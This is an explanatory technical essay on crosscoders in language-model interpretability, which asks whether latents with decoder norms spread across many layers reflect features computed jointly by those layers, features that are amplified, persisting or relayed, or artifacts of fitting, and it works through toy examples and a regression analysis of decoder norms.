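# Decoder spread in crosscoders: features that span layers, or artifacts of training

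## Crosscoders and the spread of their decoders

A crosscoder is a tool for examining the inside of a neural network. It takes the activations of several layers (the lists of numbers the layers produce while the network processes a text) and breaks them down together into simpler parts from one shared dictionary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They found that many entries in the dictionary of one of their crosscoders contributed to most or all of the language model's layers.

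Several things could produce that pattern. The layers might perform one computation together. An early layer might perform it alone, with its result staying available to later layers. Or the training procedure might favour dictionary entries shared across many layers whatever the language model does, in which case the pattern reflects the dictionary more than the model. These explanations are hard to tell apart because of how a language model passes information from layer to layer.

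### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

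Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ (leaving out normalisation) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $h'_k$ is the stream just after layer $k$'s attention has added its part.

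Because the residual stream is a sum, what one layer adds tends to stay there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. So a vector that layer 3 writes will often still be in the stream at layer 12, even if no layer in between has acted on it, and a tool that looks at both layers will find it at both.

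The sum also makes neighbouring layers nearly parallel. Layer 6 receives everything layer 5 received, plus what layer 5 added. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe two successive layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. If a computation needs only one step and the model has layers to spare, two layers could each do part of it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

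Single neurons are a poor unit for describing what a model represents, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is *superposition*: the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Many neurons share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, because each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, though, and neurons that respond to several concepts don't prove it, since Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

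In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers jointly compute one feature, roughly in parallel, as if they were one wide layer.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo superposition at a single layer. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the activation vector $a(x)$ on token $x$ it computes

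$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}\,a(x) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat a(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of one dictionary unit on that token, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

$$\|a(x) - \hat a(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

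The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The sum penalises activation, which pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

An SAE could nearly avoid the sparsity penalty by making all its activations tiny and its decoder columns very long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length one. A crosscoder instead lets the lengths vary and includes them in the penalty, which is why its decoder lengths are worth examining.

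### Latents and features

Papers in this field, including that of Lindsey and colleagues, often use the word "feature" both for what the language model represents and for what the dictionary has learned. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, use *feature* only for a concept that the language model operates on, and *latent* for a learned direction that may encode such a concept. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining a latent as something the autoencoder has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data.

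SAE latents can differ from the language model's own features in quite ordinary ways. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't activate on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. They also report that when researchers train the same SAE design on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents recur. The language model is the same in every run, so latents that vary with the random seed can't all be fixed parts of it. They advise treating SAE latents as one workable approximate decomposition among several.

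Bolik and colleagues found a related mismatch when they added adjectives one at a time to simple noun phrases. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active and some for "yellow" to become active too. The active latents did not match this pattern well, although SAEs could produce it on synthetic data whose true features the researchers had built in.

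None of these results concerns crosscoders directly, but they show why the wording matters. Anyone with the weights can check that a latent writes to fifteen layers, because that is a fact about the dictionary. Saying that a feature spans fifteen layers is a claim about the language model, and it needs further argument.

### One dictionary for many layers

Suppose a researcher trains a separate SAE on every layer of a model, and some feature sits in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 14. Each of those eleven SAEs may well learn its own latent for it. A crosscoder aims to learn one. It gives each latent a single activation per token, which it computes by adding up evidence from all the layers:

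$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L} W^{\,l}_{enc}\,a^{l}(x) + b_{enc}\Big).$$

Here $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, and every layer has its own encoder matrix $W^l_{enc}$. The nonlinearity comes after the sum, so weak signals at several layers can together switch a latent on. Each layer also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that layer from the shared activations:

$$\hat a^{\,l}(x) = W^{\,l}_{dec}\,f(x) + b^{\,l}_{dec}, \qquad l = 1,\dots,L.$$

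This version is the *acausal* crosscoder, which reads from and writes to all layers. Other variants restrict which layers a latent may read from or write to.

Latent $i$ therefore has one activation on each token and $L$ decoder vectors, one per layer. Write $d_i^{\,l}$ for the decoder vector at layer $l$, and $\|d_i^{\,l}\|$ for its length, or norm. The training loss on a token is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|a^{l}(x) - \hat a^{\,l}(x)\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|d_i^{\,l}\|\Big).$$

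The sparsity term multiplies each latent's activation by the total of its decoder norms. Take a latent with norms of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.6 at three layers, and an activation of 2 on some token. It adds vectors of length 0.2, 2.0 and 1.2 to the three reconstructions, and it costs $2 \times 1.7\lambda = 3.4\lambda$. Shrinking the activation and stretching the decoder vectors to match would change neither the reconstruction nor the cost, so the SAE's loophole is gone. A decoder vector that does nothing for the reconstruction at its layer only adds to the bill, and training tends to shrink it. (Other sparsity penalties exist, and they price the spread over layers differently.)

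The latent's *decoder-norm profile* is the list of lengths $\|d_i^{\,1}\|, \dots, \|d_i^{\,L}\|$, one for each layer. The latent shows *decoder spread* when these lengths are well above zero at many layers.

A crosscoder can treat signals at two layers as the same feature if they occur on the same tokens, even if their vectors point in quite different directions. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all layers of the residual stream and so counted a feature as the same only where it kept the same direction. The looser criterion lets a latent follow a feature whose direction drifts through the model. But one latent can also serve two layers whose signals reliably occur together, whether or not the layers took part in the same computation, so a shared latent guarantees little about how the layers are related.

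### The 18-layer crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer language model. They first normalised each layer's activations separately so that every layer counted about equally in the loss. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE on each layer with the same sparsity coefficient.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the separate SAEs did together, though at large training budgets it needed roughly twice as much computation to match their loss. The researchers concluded that the layers contain a good deal of redundant structure, meaning linearly correlated activity, which the crosscoder can describe once where separate SAEs describe it many times. That seems right, but it doesn't settle where the redundancy comes from. A residual stream that carries old information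 forward will produce plenty of it even if the layers don't compute anything jointly.

They then plotted the decoder-norm profiles of 50 random latents, rescaling each profile so that its largest value was 1. Most peaked at one layer and declined on both sides. In some, the norm dropped sharply, which means the latent belongs to a few layers. More often it declined gradually, and many latents kept a substantial norm across most or all of the model. The researchers report that the 50 were representative of what they had seen in the full dictionary.

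The rescaling makes the shapes easy to compare but hides how strongly one latent writes relative to another. The researchers based the word "substantial" on how the plots looked, without setting a threshold that would allow a count. They also asked readers to treat the whole note like results shown at a lab meeting.

A separate experiment is consistent with this. The researchers confined each latent to a window of neighbouring layers and varied the window's width from one layer, which amounts to separate SAEs, up to the whole model. The loss changed fairly steadily with the width. If most latents had needed only, say, five layers, the benefit of widening the window should have levelled off around five, but the researchers found no width at which it did.

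Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the gradual profiles are consistent with cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute a feature, but they did not adopt that interpretation. A feature could also, they wrote, be "unambiguously produced at one layer and then amplified at the next". The decoder norm would then rise over several layers even though only one of them did the original computing. They thought it would take more research, ideally circuit analysis, to interpret gradual formation with any confidence.

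That caution still looks justified. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) reports that crosscoder latents with evenly spread decoder norms take their activation, on average, from effectively only one or two layers.

### What a merged circuit diagram leaves out

Interpretability researchers want latents partly for building *circuits*, which are diagrams of how a model produces some behaviour. The nodes are components or latents, and the arrows show how one influences another. If every layer has its own dictionary, these diagrams contain a lot of repetition.

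Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which features 1 and 2 are present in the residual stream from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three features are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents: five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3. Most of the arrows between these latents would show only that a feature at one layer is still present at the next. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with arrows from 1 and 2 to 3.

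The saving grows with depth. Suppose a latent reads from layer 1 and writes to every later layer, and a latent that reads from layer 10 depends on it. A researcher can draw one arrow from layer 1 to layer 10 instead of a chain of copies. If the layers in between only carried the feature along, the shorter diagram omits nothing of interest.

If the layers were doing different things, the diagram is wrong, possibly in a way that doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. For example, layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ may each compute part of feature 3 from features 1 and 2, or perhaps layer $L+2$ computes it and layer $L+3$ just detects the result and strengthens it. A single latent could fit the activations equally well in both cases, with the same profile and the same two incoming arrows. But the cases differ if feature 1 is deleted from the stream between the two layers. If the layers share the computation,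 feature 3 loses the part that layer $L+3$ would have added. If layer $L+3$ only amplifies feature 3, it still does so as before. We can't predict from the three-node diagram which will happen.

A description is *faithful* if it matches the model's outputs and also contains the computational steps that the model actually performs. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal description a crosscoder circuit provides "likely differs from that of the underlying model". They saw each move, from neurons to SAEs and then to crosscoders, as a step further from the literal network, but they thought it quite plausible that the gain in simplicity would be worth it.

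Later writing sometimes omits this warning. Barez and colleagues, citing the 2024 note, say that crosscoders distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. Decoder norms alone can't make this distinction, because they could look the same whether a layer leaves a feature untouched or removes it and writes it back. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines how much of a model's performance can be proved from a crosscoder trained on every layer, on the principle that a good explanation should permit a short proof. The proof has to bound the error in predicting each layer's reconstruction from the previous layer's, and with current crosscoders these errors are too large for it to guarantee anything useful about a whole model. The paper's explanation is that a crosscoder without circuits leaves much of the computation unexplained, because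 the dictionary describes the activations at each layer but not how they produce the next layer's activations.

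## Five explanations for a latent that writes to many layers

A latent can get a wide decoder-norm profile in at least five ways. Suppose a latent activates on mentions of Copenhagen and writes to every layer from 4 to 14.

In *joint computation*, or cross-layer superposition, several layers would each compute part of the Copenhagen feature from the same earlier information, so layer 6 would write its part even if layer 5 had written nothing.

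*Amplification* also involves several layers, but only the earliest determines that the text mentions Copenhagen. The later layers detect the feature in the residual stream and add more of it in the same direction, so they would add none if the earliest layer had not written it.

In *persistence*, only one layer writes the feature. For example, layer 4 writes it, and the residual stream carries it unchanged to layer 14.

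In a *relay*, a later layer reads the feature and writes it again in a new direction, without changing its meaning. That layer may leave the old copy in place or remove it.

The spread may also be an *artifact of fitting*, meaning that it comes from training the crosscoder and no single feature of the model is present at all the layers the latent writes to. For example, the model might have a Copenhagen feature at layers 4 to 8 and a Denmark feature at layers 9 to 14. If the two nearly always occur on the same tokens in the training text, one latent may cover both. A latent can also write to extra layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty, whatever the model does there.

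Several of these explanations may well apply to the same latent. For example, a feature could persist for five layers, be strengthened at the sixth, and share its latent with an unrelated feature at the tenth.

Some evidence suggests that amplification occurs in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. They gave a model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and traced its answer with a separate transcoder for each layer. The resulting circuit contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. When they instead used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, the whole path collapsed into latents at layer 1. So a chain of amplifying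 steps can become one latent with a wide decoder. However, the chain was found in transcoders, and the researchers caution that a transcoder may reproduce a model's activations by a different mechanism from the model's own.

### Presence and computation

Calling a many-layer feature genuine could mean that it is present at many layers or that many layers help compute it. A persistent feature meets only the first standard, because a single layer computed it. A jointly computed feature meets both.

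Amplified and relayed features are less clear-cut. They are present at many layers, and several act on them, but only one layer determines whether the feature applies to the text. The later layers change its strength or direction. It seems better not to say they compute the feature, since they add no new evidence about the text.

Demou and colleagues use the term "global" both for features that several layers build together and for features that merely persist across many layers. This is reasonable if the aim is a dictionary that finds either kind, but the term doesn't indicate which layers computed the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, separates persistence from joint formation. It also reports finding no published bound on how many features a group of layers could hold jointly, so we can't yet predict from theory how common joint computation should be.

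Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through a latent also needs to know whether its output at one layer helped cause its output at another. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when a CLT latent writes to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3, what it reconstructs at layer 2 may have helped cause what it reconstructs at layer 3 in the original model. If so, a researcher who adds the latent's decoder vectors at both layers counts its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 already produces a change at layer 3. If the two layers had computed their parts independently, adding both vectors would be correct.

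### A four-layer example

A small made-up model makes the differences exact. It has four layers, and we can ignore attention. Let $s_\ell$ be the amount of some feature in the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the amount that layer's MLP writes. Then

$$s_\ell = s_{\ell-1} + m_\ell, \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

In joint computation, each MLP independently detects the evidence for the feature and writes part of the feature to the residual stream. If four MLPs each write 0.25, the stream holds 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after successive layers.

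Now suppose that only layer 1 recognises the evidence. It writes 0.25, and each later layer adds 0.25 only if the feature is already in the stream:

$$m_\ell = \begin{cases} 0.25 & \text{if } s_{\ell-1} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \ell = 2,3,4.$$

This is amplification. The stream again holds 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the MLP outputs are also the same as before, so no dictionary that uses only these activations can distinguish the two models. Deleting the feature after layer 1 does distinguish them, because the jointly computing model still ends with 0.75 and the amplifying model ends with 0.

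With persistence from layer 1, that layer writes the full amount at once and the stream holds 1, 1, 1, 1.

To include relay and artifacts, we need directions as well as amounts. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be orthogonal unit vectors. In the relay below, layer 3 reads the feature along $u$, erases it, and writes it along $v$. In the artifact, layer 3 erases the feature and writes a different one along $w$, and the two features always occur together in the training text.

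| Explanation | What MLPs 1 to 4 write | What the stream holds | Decoder norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | $0.25u,\ 0.25u,\ 0.25u,\ 0.25u$ | $0.25u,\ 0.5u,\ 0.75u,\ u$ | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Amplification | $0.25u,\ 0.25u,\ 0.25u,\ 0.25u$ | $0.25u,\ 0.5u,\ 0.75u,\ u$ | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Persistence | $u,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $u,\ u,\ u,\ u$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Relay | $u,\ 0,\ v-u,\ 0$ | $u,\ u,\ v,\ v$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
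| Artifact (two features merged) | $u,\ 0,\ w-u,\ 0$ | $u,\ u,\ w,\ w$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The last column shows the profile that an ideal crosscoder trained on the residual stream would have under each explanation, before any rescaling of the layers. There are only two distinct profiles across the five explanations.

The MLP outputs distinguish persistence from the other explanations, since under persistence only one MLP writes anything. The decoder directions distinguish persistence from relay. Neither distinguishes relay from the merged latent, because $v$ and $w$ are just two new directions in both cases. These two explanations differ in what the directions mean, so a researcher would have to find or write text in which one of the two merged features appears without the other.

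Some variations on the table matter for reading real data. If the relaying layer leaves the old copy in place, the stream holds $u+v$ from layer 3 on. The decoder norm there rises to 1.41, and the direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Joint computation can also make a latent's direction drift, even though no layer has copied anything. If each of the four MLPs writes its 0.25 along its own direction, all at right angles, the norms are 0.25, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.5. The cosines between neighbouring layers are then 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, and the cosine between the first and last layers is 0.5.

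### Redundancy between layers

Lindsey and colleagues took their crosscoder's lower loss as a sign of redundancy between layers. The crosscoder did better because merging ten latents into one frees nine places in the dictionary for other features. The merging did not itself lower the sparsity penalty, which counts all ten decoder norms of a latent that writes to ten layers, much as it would for ten SAE latents.

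They also compared how many active latents each method needed to describe the whole model at a given reconstruction error, and they report that the crosscoder needed dramatically fewer. Part of this difference comes from counting a shared latent once but each SAE's copy separately. They add that researchers could in principle get the same reduction by training separate SAEs and then grouping latents that activate on the same tokens, but that the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult in practice.

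The lower loss doesn't help us choose among the five explanations. In every row of the table, the stream at each layer holds a fixed vector multiplied by the same on-off signal, so one crosscoder latent can reconstruct all four layers exactly, where separate SAEs would need four latents. This is true even of the two merged features.

Much of the redundancy is visible without a crosscoder. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) compared the residual-stream vectors of adjacent layers in models of several sizes. The vectors were fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

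### Before and after an MLP

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream mixes what a layer writes with what it only passes on. Lindsey and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment by training a crosscoder on only the residual stream going into an MLP and the output that the MLP adds back. The latents could read only from the input but had to reconstruct both the input and the output. The researchers then compared each latent's decoder norms for the two.

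The latents fell into three clear clusters. Some wrote almost entirely to the input side, some almost entirely to the output side, and some had substantial norms on both. The researchers described the output-only latents as newly computed. One of these activated on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its inputs were latents for particular words of that kind in particular contexts. The researchers observed anecdotally that new latents often stood for something more abstract than the latents that fed them.

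The shared cluster matters more for decoder spread, because persistence cannot explain it. If an MLP doesn't change a feature, it writes nothing about that feature, so the feature's latent should be in the input-only cluster. When a shared latent is active, the MLP is adding something.

The angle between the latent's two decoder vectors hints at what the MLP does to the feature. If the MLP amplifies the feature, the vectors should point the same way, with a cosine near 1. If it only deletes the feature, the cosine should be near −1. If it relays the feature to a perpendicular direction, the cosine should be 0 when the old copy stays in place, and −0.71 when the MLP removes the old copy as it writes the new one.

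Lindsey and colleagues checked this for latents with between 30% and 70% of their relative decoder norm on the output side, a range they call arbitrary. The directions on the two sides were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied a lot between latents. They concluded that MLPs appear to relay many features "without nonlinear modification, but along a different axis".

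The low correlations fit relay better than they fit amplification, and a mixture of the two would account for both the positive average and the wide variation. The phrase "without nonlinear modification" is harder to accept, because each latent has one activation for both sides, so the crosscoder can only describe the MLP's output as a fixed vector times that activation. If the MLP changed the feature nonlinearly, the change would end up in other latents or in the reconstruction error, and the shared latent would look the same. The experiment also doesn't establish that the output means the same thing as the input, since an MLP that writes "Denmark" whenever it reads "Copenhagen" could also produce a shared latent with a low cosine.

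CLTs give another view of what MLPs write. If one MLP writes a feature and the residual stream carries it forward, a CLT latent for that feature needs a decoder vector only at that MLP's layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the fraction of each latent's decoder norm in later layers for two public CLTs, one for Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) and one for Gemma 2 2B (26 layers). For most latents whose encoder did not align with a single MLP neuron, this fraction was above 0.8. The late layers also had a distinct group of latents that did align with a neuron, and their fraction was around 0.5.

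Persistence alone would put these shares near zero, so the typical latent in these dictionaries must reflect something else as well. Joint computation, amplification and relay would all produce high shares, and so would an artifact, such as one latent absorbing the later steps of a longer circuit.

### Drifting directions

Lindsey and colleagues also tracked the decoder directions of their 18-layer crosscoder across layers. They picked out three contrasting latents. The first changed direction over about as many layers as its norm took to fade. The second kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was appreciable. The third wrote throughout the model, and its direction changed rapidly. In a more representative random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed strong.

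Two vectors can be much more closely aligned than chance would predict and still point in very different directions. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is far above that, but only 9% of the later vector's squared length then lies along the earlier direction.

From the drift the researchers inferred that cross-layer features are "not simply passively relayed via residual connections". (The phrase refers to persistence. In a relay, a later layer actively writes the copy.)

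Drift in a latent's decoder direction across layers counts against pure persistence. A residual connection adds the earlier vector without rotating it, so the direction would stay the same if no later layer wrote anything on the tokens where the latent is active. Multiplying a whole layer's activations by a constant wouldn't change the direction either. Drift counts equally against pure amplification, in which every layer adds to the same direction.

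But drift in a latent's decoder doesn't mean that the original feature has changed. The decoder vector at each layer is the one that best helps reconstruct that layer when the latent is active, so it includes anything else the model regularly writes on the same tokens. Suppose layer 1 writes $u$ for one feature, and layer 3 adds $w$ for a different feature that always accompanies it. The decoder vector turns from $u$ to $u+w$, a cosine of 0.71 if $u$ and $w$ are orthogonal and equally long, even though $u$ persists passively in the stream, unchanged. Drift also doesn't show that later layers helped to compute the feature, since a relay would produce it too.

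The drift is probably not entirely a peculiarity of crosscoders. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) looked for it without training a dictionary. He took pairs of sentences, one expressing a concept such as formality and one not, and calculated the direction between the two groups' average activations at each layer. For 17 concepts in 29 models, he compared the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers where each concept takes shape. Their average absolute cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.970. The directions also mattered to the model's representation, since removing one reduced the separation between the two groups by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction.

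This is one independent researcher's preprint, and its second version withdraws several claims made in the first. The method also shares a weakness with crosscoders, because the difference between the averages for formal and informal sentences includes everything the model later computes from formality. Still, the result makes it less likely that the drift comes only from how crosscoders train.

Lawson and colleagues took the opposite approach to testing persistence, training a single SAE on the residual-stream vectors of all layers and treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent has one fixed direction but a separate activation at every layer. The researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards, as it should if features persist in a fixed direction. Across millions of tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on any one token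 a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens.

That counts against persistence, but less than it seems to. Their SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each vector (32 in the main experiments), and the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. A feature that stays in the stream at constant strength could drop out of the strongest 32 as later layers add larger contributions. Its latent would then switch off even though the feature is still there.

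Another possible explanation is that the residual stream's whole coordinate system shifts with depth, changing the direction of every feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) raises this as a reason why latents with different directions at different layers may still mean the same thing. If this were the main cause of drift, one linear map per layer should realign the features. Lawson and colleagues tried something similar by passing each layer's activations through a *tuned lens*, a learned map into the final layer's coordinates. Their latents were not obviously active at more layers. However, a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so it may not be the map that best aligns individual features.

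Researchers have also used directions to work out where a feature came from. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) takes SAE latents from the stream after a layer and looks for the most similar directions in the stream before it and in the outputs of its attention and MLP. If only the earlier stream contains a close match, the paper treats the feature as probably carried over, which corresponds to persistence. If only the MLP or attention output contains one, it treats the feature as probably new. A match in both places suggests that the layer processed an existing feature, as happens in amplification.

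They then checked which of these matches were active on the same tokens in Gemma 2 2B. The share of latents whose only active match was in the earlier stream began to rise from about layer 16, and the share whose only active match was in the MLP fell after layer 18. New features seem to become rarer late in the model, where most are carried over from earlier layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found similar continuity in image models. For every pair of adjacent layers, the next-layer latent with the most similar direction was part of the circuit, and in most layers it also had the strongest connection.

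These methods can miss connections between latents that point in different directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often this happens between layers 7 and 8 of the small model Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the MLP's output together predict a latent in the later stream. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and recorded whether the later latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. It did in 38,125 cases, and in 88% of those the later latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both of the others. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, the share was 53.6%.

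The results are preliminary and concern separate SAEs, but they show that a low cosine between two layers is weak evidence of a break. If a crosscoder latent changes direction sharply at layer 8, the MLP may have used the earlier feature to build the later one, and we cannot tell from the angle alone whether it copied the earlier feature or computed something new.

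## What a decoder norm measures

A crosscoder's decoder vectors come from a least-squares fit, so we can calculate what their lengths measure. The calculation also explains why features with quite different histories can have the same profile.

### The decoder as a regression

Take a single latent, hold its activations $f$ fixed, and leave out the sparsity penalty. Let $a^l$ be the activation vector at layer $l$ after subtracting its average over all tokens. The best decoder vector for that layer is the $d^l$ that minimises

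$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a^l - f\,d^l\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a^l\|^2 - 2\,d^l\cdot\mathbb{E}[f\,a^l] + \mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\|d^l\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to $d^l$ to zero gives

$$d^l = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,a^l]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}.$$

This is the slope from an ordinary linear regression of the layer's activation on the latent's. The denominator is the same at every layer, so the shape of the decoder-norm profile depends only on $\mathbb{E}[f\,a^l]$, which measures how the latent and the layer vary together. (If training also fits the decoder bias, the denominator becomes the variance of $f$, which is also the same at every layer.) The formula does not identify which layer wrote the vector or whether anything wrote it again later.

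In practice a crosscoder learns its activations and decoders at the same time. The problem remains, because at a minimum of the loss each decoder must still be the best one for the learned activations. The sparsity penalty then shortens the decoder vectors somewhat.

For a latent that is either off or on at strength 1, the formula is easy to picture. The decoder vector is the average of $a^l$ over the tokens where the latent is on. More generally, if $v$ is the decoder's direction and the fit includes a bias, the norm is

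$$\|d^l\| = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_f},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the latent and the layer's activation along $v$, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are their standard deviations. So a norm can be small because the layer is only loosely related to the latent, or because the layer contains a perfectly reliable signal that happens to be weak. The profile doesn't tell us which.

A latent can even write to layers before the one where the model computes its feature. Suppose a model first computes a "Scandinavian capital" feature at layer 10, and at layer 2 has only separate vectors for the names Copenhagen, Oslo and Stockholm. These vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and the three names are equally rare. For a latent that tracks the capital feature, the best decoder at layer 2 is then the average of the three name vectors, which has length 0.58. At layer 10 the model adds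 a new vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and the decoder norm rises to 1.15. Rescaling the norms to a maximum of 1 makes the latent appear to be at half strength at layer 2, eight layers before the model computes the feature.

A real dictionary has many latents, so the fit becomes a multiple regression, and each decoder vector measures how the layer's activation changes with its latent when the other latents stay the same. If the dictionary also has a latent for each of the three names, those latents can account for layer 2 without a contribution from the capital latent. If the capital latent's activation is always exactly the sum of the other three, the regression has no unique solution, and the sparsity penalty determines how much each of the four latents contributes to the layer. A latent's profile therefore depends on the rest of the dictionary, and adding latents can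 narrow it even though the language model hasn't changed.

The decoder norm is also silent on which layers' inputs switch the latent on, which a separate score, functional coherence, measures.

### A ramp made of sudden steps

A latent has one activation shared by all layers and a fixed decoder norm at each layer, so it can represent only one pattern of growth across layers, whatever the text. If a feature appears at different depths in different contexts, the fitted norms average over those contexts.

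It seems likely that this happens. A model might recognise Copenhagen from the name at layer 1, but need several more layers to get there from "the city with the Little Mermaid". Take a four-layer model in which the feature always appears suddenly at full strength and stays, and suppose it appears at each of the four layers in a quarter of contexts:

| Feature appears at | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
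|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average, and fitted profile** | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0.75** | **1** |

This is exactly the ramp that joint computation and amplification produced in the earlier four-layer example, although no context here contains any gradual growth.

The activations differ between this case and real gradual growth, even though the profile is the same. With sudden onsets, the latent always predicts 0.5 at layer 2, while the stream holds either 0 or 1. A researcher could plot the projection of that layer's activations onto the decoder direction, using only tokens where the latent is active. Gradual growth would give one cluster around 0.5, and sudden onsets would give two, around 0 and 1. Other features that overlap with the direction would spread the clusters out, but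 two well-separated clusters should still be visible.

The crosscoder could also avoid the averaging by learning four latents, one for each row of the table. An acausal encoder can tell the rows apart because it can subtract the evidence at layer 2 from the evidence at layer 3 to detect a feature that has just appeared. The four latents would reconstruct every layer perfectly. They would also incur no more sparsity penalty than the single ramp, since the decoder norms of the active latent add up to 2.5 on average, the same total as for the ramp. But they would take up four places in the dictionary instead of one, so a crosscoder with a small dictionary is more likely to learn the single latent with the misleading ramp.

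Lawson and colleagues, whose SAE gives each latent a separate activation at every layer, measured how much the active layer varies from token to token. For latent $j$ on token $t$, they turned the activations into a distribution over layers,

$$P(L=\ell \mid t,j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})},$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the latent's activation on the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$. If the latent is active at only one layer, this distribution has a variance of zero. They then compared the variance on single tokens with the variance for the same latent over all tokens. By the law of total variance,

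$$\mathrm{Var}(L \mid j) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid t,j)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid t,j]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the spread over layers within a token. The second is the variation between tokens in where the latent is active.

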